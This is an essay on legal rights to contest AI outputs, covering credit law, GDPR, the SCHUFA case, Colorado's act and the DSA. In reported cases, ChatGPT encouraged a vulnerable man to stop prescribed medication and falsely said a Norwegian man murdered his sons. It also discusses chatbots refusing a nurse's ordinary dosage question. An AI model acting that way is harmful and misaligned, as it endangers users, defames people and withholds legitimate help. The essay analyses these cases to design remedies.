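# What a meaningful right to contest the outputs of general-purpose AI models would require

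## How the right to contest works for credit and benefit decisions

A right to contest is a legal right to challenge a decision or statement before someone with the authority to reconsider and correct it. Courts and public agencies have long heard such appeals and complaints. From the 1970s onward, legislators extended the idea to decisions about loans, jobs and monthly benefits, which banks, employers and welfare offices made from files and later with software.

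A credit or benefit decision turns facts about one person into a score or a yes or no. General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many tasks and have no such fixed form. A model's output is whatever it produces in response to a request, whether text, an image, a refusal, or an action such as sending an email. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own service or decisions, such as a landlord, bank or hospital. An affected person is anyone whom an output harms or against whom someone uses it, even if that person has never used the model.

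The same question can also produce different answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Based on the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, $T$, controls how much the draws vary. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always draws the most likely token, while higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Suppose that halfway through an answer about a woman's career, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "resigned" and 0.2 to "was", which would begin "was dismissed". Of ten people who ask the same question, about seven will read that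 she resigned and about two that her employer dismissed her. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer will differ too.

### One refused loan

A hypothetical applicant, Dana, asks an American bank for a $12,000 car loan. The bank's software computes a score of 588 from her application and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The bank refuses the loan because it lends only to applicants who score above 620. Her report includes three missed payments that belong to another woman with a similar name.

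Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, the bank must notify Dana of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must also give her the specific principal reasons for the refusal, such as "late payments on past debts", or tell her that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. Saying only that she fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. Because the bank relied on a credit report, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires it to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it.

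Dana now knows that missed payments lowered her score. This is an explanation, an account of how the outcome came about. She does not have a justification, an account of why the refusal is acceptable under a stated rule or standard. She may also see some recourse, a change she can make herself to get a different outcome, such as paying down a card before she applies again. Recourse is little use to her here because the missed payments are not hers.

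So she disputes the entry. The bureau must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. Within five business days it must pass her dispute to the company that reported the payments, which must also investigate. The bureau must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If it decides the entry is right, Dana can add a short statement of her side to the file. If she wins, she can have the bureau send the correction to anyone who received the old report for a credit decision in the previous six months.

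A remedy is what a person gets after a successful contest. Dana's remedy is a corrected report, not a loan. Neither statute requires the bank to reconsider her application. If she calls and the bank agrees to do so, a loan officer will compare the corrected report with the lending policy and either reverse the refusal or confirm it.

People who lose a public benefit have a stronger right to contest the decision than people who are denied credit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the state cuts off their payments. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government AI systems, builds on that case law and states that a notice must be understandable and detailed enough for people to know what they have to present to contest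 the decision. Claimants can also check the decision against public eligibility rules, whereas a bank largely writes its own lending policy. But the right is hard to use because many claimants cannot pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and appeals take time away from work and caregiving.

### Europe: contesting the decision itself

Unlike the American credit statutes, European law lets Dana's counterpart in Lyon challenge the refusal itself and not only the data behind it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies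 on contract or consent must provide safeguards, which under Article 22(3) include at least the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to ...".

The wording of Article 22 limits the right to contest. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves out those in which a person plays a real part. Since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of 2023, however, a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws heavily on it. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, as it may for benefits or taxes, Article 22(3) does not apply, and people have whatever safeguards that statute contains. The GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, with a possible extension of two more, but Article 22(3) sets no grounds for a contest and no test for the reviewer to apply. It also does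 not mention reasons, so people must rely on the Dun and Bradstreet judgment and Article 86 of the EU AI Act to obtain them.

The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions with listed exceptions, and objects that the Commission wants to move away from it. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise draft among national governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks with the European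 Parliament were still to come. So the wording above is still the law in December 2026.

### The case for an individual right

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22(3). In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that it should have one, modelled on due process and adapted to automated decisions. They disagreed mainly with other American reformers, whose proposals then relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, which regulators or companies carry out without hearing from individuals. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right in addition to these measures.

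An audit may find that a scoring system wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and the company may then lower the rate. Dana would still not know that she is among the 2%, and she would still not have a car loan. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises Kaminski and Urban's argument that contesting, besides catching errors, serves fairness, justice and consistency, and makes both the system and its outcomes more legitimate. It adds this legitimacy even when the challenge fails, because the person has had a hearing.

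Kaminski and Urban also acknowledge the difficulties. Nobody knows how much a serious right to contest would reduce the savings that lead organisations to automate. Reviewers may reject good challenges because of automation bias, a tendency to trust the machine's answer. And people cannot use the right if they never learn that a machine was involved. These are reasons to design the procedure carefully, and much of the article is about how to do so.

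Kaminski and Urban sort contestation procedures along two axes. The first is whether the procedure is a rule or a standard. A contestation rule fixes in advance what notice people get, how long they have to complain, how long the organisation has to answer, and what form a complaint must take. A contestation standard declares that a right to contest exists and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may be private companies. The second axis is whether the procedure is substantive, with grounds on which a challenge can succeed, or procedural, with a process that isn't tied to any particular grounds. Together, the axes give four archetypes, which Kaminski and Urban examine through the GDPR, the US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright, the US law on disputed credit card charges, and the European "right to be forgotten", under which people can have search engines remove certain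 links about them.

Dana's two options differ on both dimensions of this scheme. The credit-report dispute is a rule with substance because it has a 30-day deadline and she wins if the entry is inaccurate or the bureau cannot verify it. Article 22(3) is a standard with procedure only. It is broader, since she can contest the refusal itself, but the bank that refused her also decides what counts as a good objection. This trade-off matters for general-purpose models because a standard is easy to apply to new kinds of output, but a reluctant company can make it meaningless much more easily than a rule.

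### Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act

Colorado has since passed a law creating a right that combines the two approaches. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, but never implemented it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaced that act with narrower duties. It applies to decisions that deployers make on or after 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can use the right yet. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

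The act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, but exempts many insurers and health-care organisations that are subject to other rules. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when software does not decide alone, as long as an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, with instructions for getting more information and exercising their rights.

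The person can then ask the company to correct factually wrong personal data, though not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can also ask for a human being to review and reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have enough information to understand how the software's output arose, and not default to that output. These requirements are demanding, but the "commercially reasonable" qualifier could excuse a company from holding a review. If the company refuses either request, the person cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a fixable violation.

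How much of this applies in practice depends on rules that the state was still drafting in October 2026 and must adopt by 1 January. The act requires a description of the decision but not the reasons for it. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed requiring the principal reasons as well. Business and privacy advocates both criticized a revised draft of 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to a presumption that an output influenced the decision whenever it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that this would cover a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software. That is true, but the draft lets the company rebut the presumption with evidence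 of independent review. Without the presumption, Dana would have to prove what a loan officer was thinking. The privacy group EPIC complained that many of the draft rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility.

California's rules, which also start on 1 January, apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. But in those cases, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, subject to some exceptions.

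The Colorado act excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language, provided that no one markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and that an acceptable-use policy forbids such use. The act therefore does not cover a chatbot's false remark about someone to a curious neighbour. Where the act does apply, its bar on correcting opinions and predictions could limit what people can correct. If a landlord has a language model assess an applicant and it writes "likely to be a difficult tenant", the applicant can correct the dates of her previous tenancy, but probably not that assessment.

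### Five assumptions

These procedures differ, but they all depend on an identifiable decision, a known subject, a stored record, a standard of correctness, and someone who can reverse the outcome. Credit and benefit cases usually have all five, which is why the statutes cover these conditions only briefly.

Dana's bank decided on a particular day to refuse her, and no one disputes that this decision is what she is contesting. A general-purpose model may produce a damaging paragraph without anyone having decided anything. The bank also knew whom it was refusing and where to send the notice, whereas a developer whose model writes about a private individual usually doesn't know that she exists, or which of several people with her name the text concerns.

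The right to contest depends on stored records more than it seems to. The bureau can investigate because it holds the disputed entry, and Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. Landau and colleagues also recommend that a contestable government system be able to reproduce a decision, so that "the same inputs must produce the same outputs at the time of challenge". A conventional credit score can meet that test with version control and saved data, but a model that samples its answers may give a different output a minute later even if the system hasn't changed.

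With a standard of correctness, a reviewer knows what would count as a mistake. The reviewer can check whether Dana missed three payments, or whether a benefit claimant's income is over the limit. Landau and colleagues list other ways for a decision to go wrong, including biased training data, software that misstates the law, and a person who misreads the machine's recommendation, but in each case a reviewer has some fact or rule to check against. A reviewer can also check whether a chatbot invented a criminal conviction, but has no such fact or rule for judging an unflattering summary of someone's career in which each sentence is accurate.

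Finally, somebody at the bank can approve the loan, and a benefits agency can restart the payments. But when a model produces a false statement about Dana, the company running the chatbot may be unable to change the model. The developer can change it but can't take back the answers that strangers have already read.

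## Deciding which outputs can be contested

Most of what a general-purpose model produces harms nobody, and the harmful outputs do their damage in very different ways. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the proper way to contest a model depends partly on whether it evaluates people or generates text and images. General-purpose models do both, sometimes in one conversation, so a right to contest them has to sort outputs rather than models. Five classes cover most disputes:

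1. An output used to decide about a person. A landlord pastes 40 rental applications into a chatbot, asks it to rank them, and offers the flat to the applicant at the top.
2. A statement about a person. A neighbour asks a chatbot about Dana and reads that her last employer dismissed her for theft, which is false.
3. A refusal or account restriction. A chatbot declines to tell a nurse at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous, or the company suspends her account for asking.
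4. Wrong advice to a user. A chatbot tells a man that he can safely stop taking his prescribed medication.
5. Content that harms a group without naming anyone. When users ask for a crime story, a chatbot usually makes the thief a Roma man.

An output can move from one class to another. If Dana's neighbour is also a manager and turns her down for a job because of the answer, the statement becomes part of a decision.

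The table shows whether the five assumptions behind the older rights hold for each class. It splits the third class into suspensions and refusals because their results differ.

| Output | Identifiable decision | Known subject | Stored record | Standard of correctness | Someone who can reverse it | Does the old right fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's ranking | Yes, the choice of tenant | Yes | If the landlord keeps the chat | Facts and discrimination law | The landlord, until someone signs the lease | Whole |
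| False statement about Dana | No | Not until she complains | In the neighbour's chat | For facts, not opinions | Only for future answers | In part |
| Account suspension | Yes | Yes | In the company's files | The company's terms | The company | Whole |
| Refusal to answer | Doubtful | Yes | In the user's chat | Often unwritten | The company | In part |
| Wrong medical advice | No | Yes | In the user's chat | Often, medical guidance | Nobody, once the user has acted | In part |
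| Stereotyped crime stories | No | No | Scattered over many chats | Disputed | Only the developer, by changing the model | Not at all |

The landlord is in the same position as Dana's bank, since an applicant has been refused and a person can reconsider the refusal. The weak points are the record and the standard, and a legislature can require landlords to keep records just as it requires banks to. In a chapter whose abstract The Living Library reposted, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt goes further, arguing that people must be able to contest in court legally relevant decisions that rest on language models, and that explaining how the model produced its output will not be enough in the long run. Researchers should also test scientifically whether such models are fair and reliable.

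Account suspensions are just as suitable for contest in principle, but reviewers may not get the record they need even when the company holds it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, hears disputes between users and social media companies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review the vast majority of its account-suspension cases. Nothing suggests that chatbot companies would be more forthcoming without a legal duty.

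A single refusal is harder to contest than a suspension. Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, observed that developers don't write all of a chatbot's content policies as rules, and implement some at the technical level. So a reviewer may have no written rule for judging the model's refusal to answer the nurse. But the nurse also loses less than a suspended user, because she can rephrase the question or ask another model.

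For statements about people, the old law carries over from Dana's dispute with the credit bureau, not from an appeal against the bank's refusal. She could dispute the missed payments without showing that anyone had made a decision. The GDPR likewise requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, whether or not they use it for a decision. This time, however, Dana has no entry that someone can delete.

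A right to contest outputs suits wrong advice less well. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* investigation in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine. He later described a long psychological crisis that nearly killed him. He could have asked the company to review those answers, and a review might have protected other users. But it could not have undone the harm to him, so a compensation claim suits him better than an appeal.

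The crime stories don't fit at all. Any one of them may be unobjectionable, since a crime story needs a criminal. The harm becomes visible only when someone checks who is cast as the thief across hundreds of stories, and no reader has a better claim than another to bring a complaint. Cohen and Suzor argue for collective contestation, in which groups pool evidence, money and expertise to challenge a company's choices. They add that polling users is a poor substitute, because a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a minority.

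### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

The landlord may reply that the chatbot only made a suggestion and that he chose the tenant himself. A German credit agency made much the same argument before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in the *SCHUFA* case (C‑634/21, 2023).

SCHUFA gives its clients scores that predict people's behaviour, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative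 court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could already count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The CJEU found that the score met all three conditions in Article 22:

- A decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- Solely automated processing. Software calculated the score from personal data.
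- A legal or similarly significant effect. The judges relied here on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that a low one leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases".

The score was therefore a decision in its own right. The judges also considered that if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one, because it generally doesn't have that information. Splitting the work between two companies would have let both avoid Article 22.

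According to a 2023 analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one factor among several.

### The landlord and the chatbot

Suppose the landlord and his applicants live in the EU. The ranking uses personal data to evaluate people's finances and reliability, which matches the GDPR's definition of profiling, and a home matters at least as much as a loan. If he simply offers the flat to whoever ranks first, the SCHUFA reasoning seems to apply, though several points remain untested.

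One difficulty is showing heavy reliance. SCHUFA's clients, the German banks, had refused many people, so a court could find a pattern. A landlord with one flat makes only one choice, which is too few to show a pattern. A letting agency that fills 300 flats a year and departs from the ranking six times has followed it 98% of the time, which is much more like the banks' record. Even that figure is not conclusive, because a careful agent might have reached the same answers independently, as Crenshaw objected in the debate over Colorado's rules.

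Reliance can also differ between applicants. Suppose the landlord interviews the top five and chooses among them on his own judgment. The ranking is a preliminary step for those five, but it decides the outcome for the other 35, because he never looks at them again. A court that asked only how he picked the winner would overlook those 35, who have the best reason to complain.

It is also less clear who is responsible. SCHUFA designed and sold its scores for lenders to use, while a chatbot company may not know that the landlord's ranking exists. The landlord wrote the request, so a court might treat him as having made both the ranking and the decision. The applicants would then have someone to complain to, but he couldn't explain how the model had weighed their incomes against their references. In OQ's case the bank also lacked that information but the agency had it, whereas here it's possible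 that nobody does.

If the applicants won on all these points, they would get more than a right to contest. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies, outside its exceptions, even if nobody invokes it. The landlord would probably rely on the exception for contracts, arguing that he needed the ranking to enter into one. This argument is weak because he could have read all 40 applications in an afternoon. If it failed and no other exception applied, he would have had no right to decide that way.

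### Rules that reach generated content directly

Article 22 does not help Dana when the neighbour only reads the false answer, because it applies only to decisions. Some newer rules apply to the content itself and do not require a decision.

China's rules are the most direct. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) forbids infringing other people's rights to reputation, honour, privacy and personal information, and requires effective steps to make generated content more accurate. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Article 15 requires providers to set up a way for the public to complain, and to handle complaints and give feedback promptly, while Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities. Providers that discover illegal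 content must also stop generating it and correct the model, for instance through further training.

On paper, this covers Dana's case better than Article 22 does, because it protects people who are not users and applies whether or not anyone made a decision. But the value of such a broad complaint duty depends on the standards reviewers apply. Article 4 also requires content to uphold "core socialist values", so people can use the same channel to complain about a false accusation or about political dissent.

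In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI that requires activities throughout an AI system's life to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 14, states that join must provide remedies for human rights violations, including enough information for people to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed. This would cover the landlord's ranking. It would help less with a statement nobody has acted on, although Dana could still argue that the statement violated her right to a private life.

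The Council of Europe's more recent *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals specifically with generated content. It concentrates on freedom of expression and largely leaves aside privacy and discrimination. It treats biased or misleading output as a threat to people's right to receive information and form opinions, and warns that badly designed filters can amount to censorship. It also finds a considerable gap in how undue restrictions on expression are monitored, which supports giving users some way to challenge refusals. The note offers guidance to governments and companies but creates no right that a user could enforce.

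### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed complaint procedure, but it was designed for material that users post. Article 16 of the final text published by the Council of the European Union requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to accept notices about illegal content from anyone. A notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact electronic location, such as a web address. If a hosting service suspends a user's account over illegal or forbidden content, Article 17 requires it to give the user specific reasons. Online platforms, which also spread the stored information to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them using automation alone.

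A chatbot's answer fits this scheme badly. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that outputs are not hosted content, because the model, not the user, writes them. They argue that the DSA does cover users' prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can configure and publish. If someone published a custom GPT whose stored instructions called Dana a thief, she could send OpenAI a notice with a link to it. If the model made the same accusation by itself in her neighbour's private chat, there would be no hosted item for her to link to.

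On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, says this category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service", which qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks to fundamental rights, minors, elections and users' well-being.

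It is unsettled how far this applies to ordinary chat. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so about half of its answers involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate the service's functions. They suggest that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is, according to a Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

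These extra duties require OpenAI to look for problems across the whole service and to let auditors and researchers check its work, but they don't give Dana a right to have her case reviewed. They are therefore better suited to the crime stories, which the individual right doesn't cover.

OpenAI already accepts complaints about services other than search. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ordinary ChatGPT among the covered services and states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". Its page *Transparency & content moderation* says only that, after restricting an account, the company "may" notify the user with reasons and, on appeal, "may" reassess. OpenAI promises to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds, but does not commit to hearing every appeal.

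*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's reporting form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. In two weeks OpenAI replied once, without indicating which report it was answering. The test was small, and OpenAI may have treated 20 reports from one account as a batch. Still, a user who had received dangerous advice could not have learned from that reply what OpenAI had decided.

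### The case against a broad right

The right to contest should cover statements as well as decisions, though some critics would limit it to decisions. They argue that nobody decided to call Dana a thief, since software drew the words from a probability distribution, and that without a decision there is nothing to appeal. SCHUFA weakens this argument where other people act on an output, because the judges looked at the output's effect rather than at what the agency called it. Where nobody acts on the output, the critics are right that Article 22 offers nothing. But credit-report disputes and defamation claims have never required a decision, so the right to contest statements should follow a different legal model.

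The free-expression objection is more serious. A developer's cheapest response to a complaint about a name is an output filter, software that checks answers and blocks listed information. The filter would remove the false accusation against Dana, but it might also remove accurate reporting about a convicted fraudster who filed the same form. Users have a right to receive information, and the Council of Europe's warning about disproportionate filters applies to this response.

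A procedure can reduce that danger by making the company check the claim before it blocks anything. Similarly, under the DSA, a notice gives a hosting service legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so a doubtful complaint creates less pressure to delete. A right to contest can also serve free expression, because the nurse who contests a refusal is asking for more information. The objection still largely holds for contests over fiction and over opinions about public figures. If any offended reader could have a type of story blocked, developers would soon block many types of story.

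The number of people involved also matters. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026. If one in 10,000 of them filed a contest each month, OpenAI would receive about 18,600 a month, or 223,000 a year. By comparison, RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, just over half of them within its scope.

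Many contests may also have no merit. Automattic's *Report Appeals* gives figures for users of Tumblr, the company's blogging service, who appealed against decisions on their earlier reports. Automattic classed 159 of the 161 appeals as invalid and rejected the other two. These are small numbers from a different kind of service, and the company was judging appeals against its own decisions. Still, they suggest that a large share of complaints can fail at the first check. That makes the volume more manageable, but a company could also use the check to dismiss inconvenient complaints as invalid.

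Filtering complaints is a better response to their volume than denying people any right to contest outputs. The DSA lets platforms decline outside dispute settlement when a dispute about the same information, on the same grounds, has already been resolved. A chatbot company could similarly group complaints about the same false statement. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes another way to reduce the work. Companies would give individual reasons for decisions with significant consequences. Where explaining each output is infeasible, they would publish stable principles for what the system will and will not do, and provide a predictable way to ask for a second look.

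Finally, some people will present a disagreement as an error. A restaurant owner may dislike a fair summary of mixed reviews, and a senator may object to the word "controversial". The company can ask each of them to identify a specific claim and explain what is wrong with it, as in a substantiated notice under the DSA. The senator would then probably have nothing to contest. Some arguments about values should still be heard, though. If critics think a model applies "controversial" mainly to politicians of one party, they are challenging a general practice and should use Cohen and Suzor's collective route.

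### Choosing a threshold

Existing laws already contain several possible thresholds, and they admit different cases.

The DSA's test for notices is illegality, which gives reviewers a recognisable standard and protects lawful speech. Under this test, the accusation in Dana's case could be contested if it amounts to unlawful defamation. But the test would exclude much dangerous advice and most mistaken refusals, because they are lawful, and people may need a lawyer to know whether the output they are complaining about is illegal.

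In the landlord's case, the natural test is whether the landlord relied on the output. SCHUFA requires drawing "strongly" on a score, while Colorado's act requires only material influence. The lower test is fairer to applicants, who cannot see how much the landlord relied on the output. For statements, however, any reliance test comes too late, because Dana would have to wait until someone had refused her a job, and then find out why, before she could contest the statement.

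A test based on seriousness of harm works for more of the classes. It would let people contest the false accusation and the medication advice, but not a wrong date in a biography. However, a reviewer has to predict the harm before investigating. One solution is to assume at the entry stage that the complaint is true and ask how bad the consequences would be. A false theft accusation would pass easily, while the restaurant owner's complaint about tone would not. Seriousness alone would still let people contest an opinion that ruins a politician's career, so statements need a second test as well.

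A further requirement could be that the output contains a checkable error. Dana would have to identify a claim that evidence can show to be false, which would exclude most disputes about opinion. The requirement needs one exception for privacy, because a chatbot that reveals the correct home address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner has made no error.

No single test works for all five classes, so each needs its own. An applicant should be able to contest a ranking that materially influenced a significant decision about her. A person whom a model describes should have to identify a checkable falsehood or a disclosure of private information that would cause serious harm if her account is true. Account suspensions should qualify automatically, since the company has acted against a known customer and can count the cases in advance. For single refusals and bad advice, a report form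 with a guaranteed answer is enough in most cases, but a user who faces serious physical or financial harm should get a full review. Complaints about the treatment of a group should go to a collective procedure that uses a large sample of outputs as evidence and doesn't require anyone to prove they were personally harmed.

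## Deciding who may contest

When a bank refuses an applicant, that person is both its customer and the person described in its file. With a general-purpose model, the user, the person described and the person refused can all be different people. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant's husband, and it invents a fraud conviction. The landlord is the user, the answer describes the husband, and the applicant loses the flat. A law on contesting outputs therefore has to define who has standing, which is the legal entitlement to bring a challenge.

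### Six possible contesters

Users know the most about an output because they have the question, the answer and the date. They also need advice they can rely on. Months before ChatGPT's release, Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argued that patients who consulted health chatbots had little means of contesting wrong advice and should have a right to do so. But users also write the prompts, so they could misuse a right to contest. A user could coax a model into insulting him and then complain, or contest refusals repeatedly until a tired reviewer approves instructions for making a poison.

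The person an output describes has the strongest interest in correcting a false statement, but usually has the least information and may not know that the output exists. That person could also use a complaint to hide something true, as a convicted fraudster might.

The applicant the landlord rejected knows that she did not get the flat, but she may not know that a model ranked her. She has little scope to abuse a right to contest, except that a full explanation of why she came 31st could reveal the incomes and references of the 39 other applicants.

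Relatives matter most when the person harmed cannot act. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes the lawsuit of a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after a final conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In Europe, she could not have relied on the GDPR because it does not protect the data of people who have died, although national laws may. But a controlling parent or spouse could file a contest to read someone's private chats, so anyone who represents a living adult should have to show that person's permission.

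A group can have an interest that none of its members could pursue alone. In the case of the stereotyped crime stories, a Roma association could run the test and bring the complaint. But the association may speak for people who never chose it, and its leaders may want to suppress fair criticism along with prejudice.

Public-interest bodies, such as consumer and privacy organisations, often have lawyers and technical staff. But they haven't suffered the harm themselves and may pick cases for publicity. Article 80 of the GDPR limits this risk by admitting only non-profit bodies that are active in data protection. A person can authorise such a body to complain on their behalf, and member states may also let these bodies complain without anyone's authorisation.

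The people and groups who might contest an output need different powers. Anyone who sees a harmful output should be able to report it, since the company can check a report without disclosing anything to the person who sent it. Only the person harmed by the output, or someone acting for them, should be able to demand an individual decision and see the evidence. Groups and public-interest bodies should be able to use the collective procedure, but not see private chats.

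### People who never learn what a model wrote about them

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an idealised contest into six steps, beginning with the person learning of the harm. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, learned of it by asking ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The full text is in the complaint that noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. In noyb's *AI hallucinations*, Holmen says that what scares him most is that someone could read the answer and believe it, and he cannot find out whether anyone has.

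Search engines pose a milder version of this problem. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that people use the right to be forgotten by submitting specific web addresses to the search engine. They can find most of these addresses by searching their own names. A chatbot's answer has no web address, and Dana's neighbour may get a different answer from the one Dana gets.

When a deployer uses a model in decisions about people, the simplest solution is to make it tell them so, as Colorado's act will require after an adverse outcome. This adds little privacy risk because a landlord, for example, already has the applicants' contact details. A legislature could also require the landlord to give each applicant the passage about them, with the other applicants' details removed. But this doesn't help Dana, whose neighbour asked about her only out of curiosity. No reasonable law would make people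 disclose every question they ask about someone else.

The developer could instead scan all chats for names and write to the people mentioned, but this would intrude too much on privacy. The developer would have to search private conversations on a vast scale and find contact details for strangers. It would also expose its users. For example, a woman who asks whether her violent former partner has a criminal record does not want him to learn that she asked.

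Self-search tools leave the checking to the person described. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) introduces one called LMP2, which shows people what personal details a model associates with their name. For ordinary users, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 11 kinds of detail with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. In studies with EU residents, 72% of participants wanted control over such associations. But a tool that looks for details like hair colour could easily miss an invented crime. Asking the model open questions is also unreliable. If the theft accusation appeared in one answer out of 50, Dana would have only an 18% chance of seeing it if she asked ten times.

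Dana would also have to give her name, and perhaps her town and employer, to the company she is checking. A tool that shows her what a model reveals about her could show a stalker the same thing. The tool could require proof of identity, but the stalker could still ask the chatbot directly.

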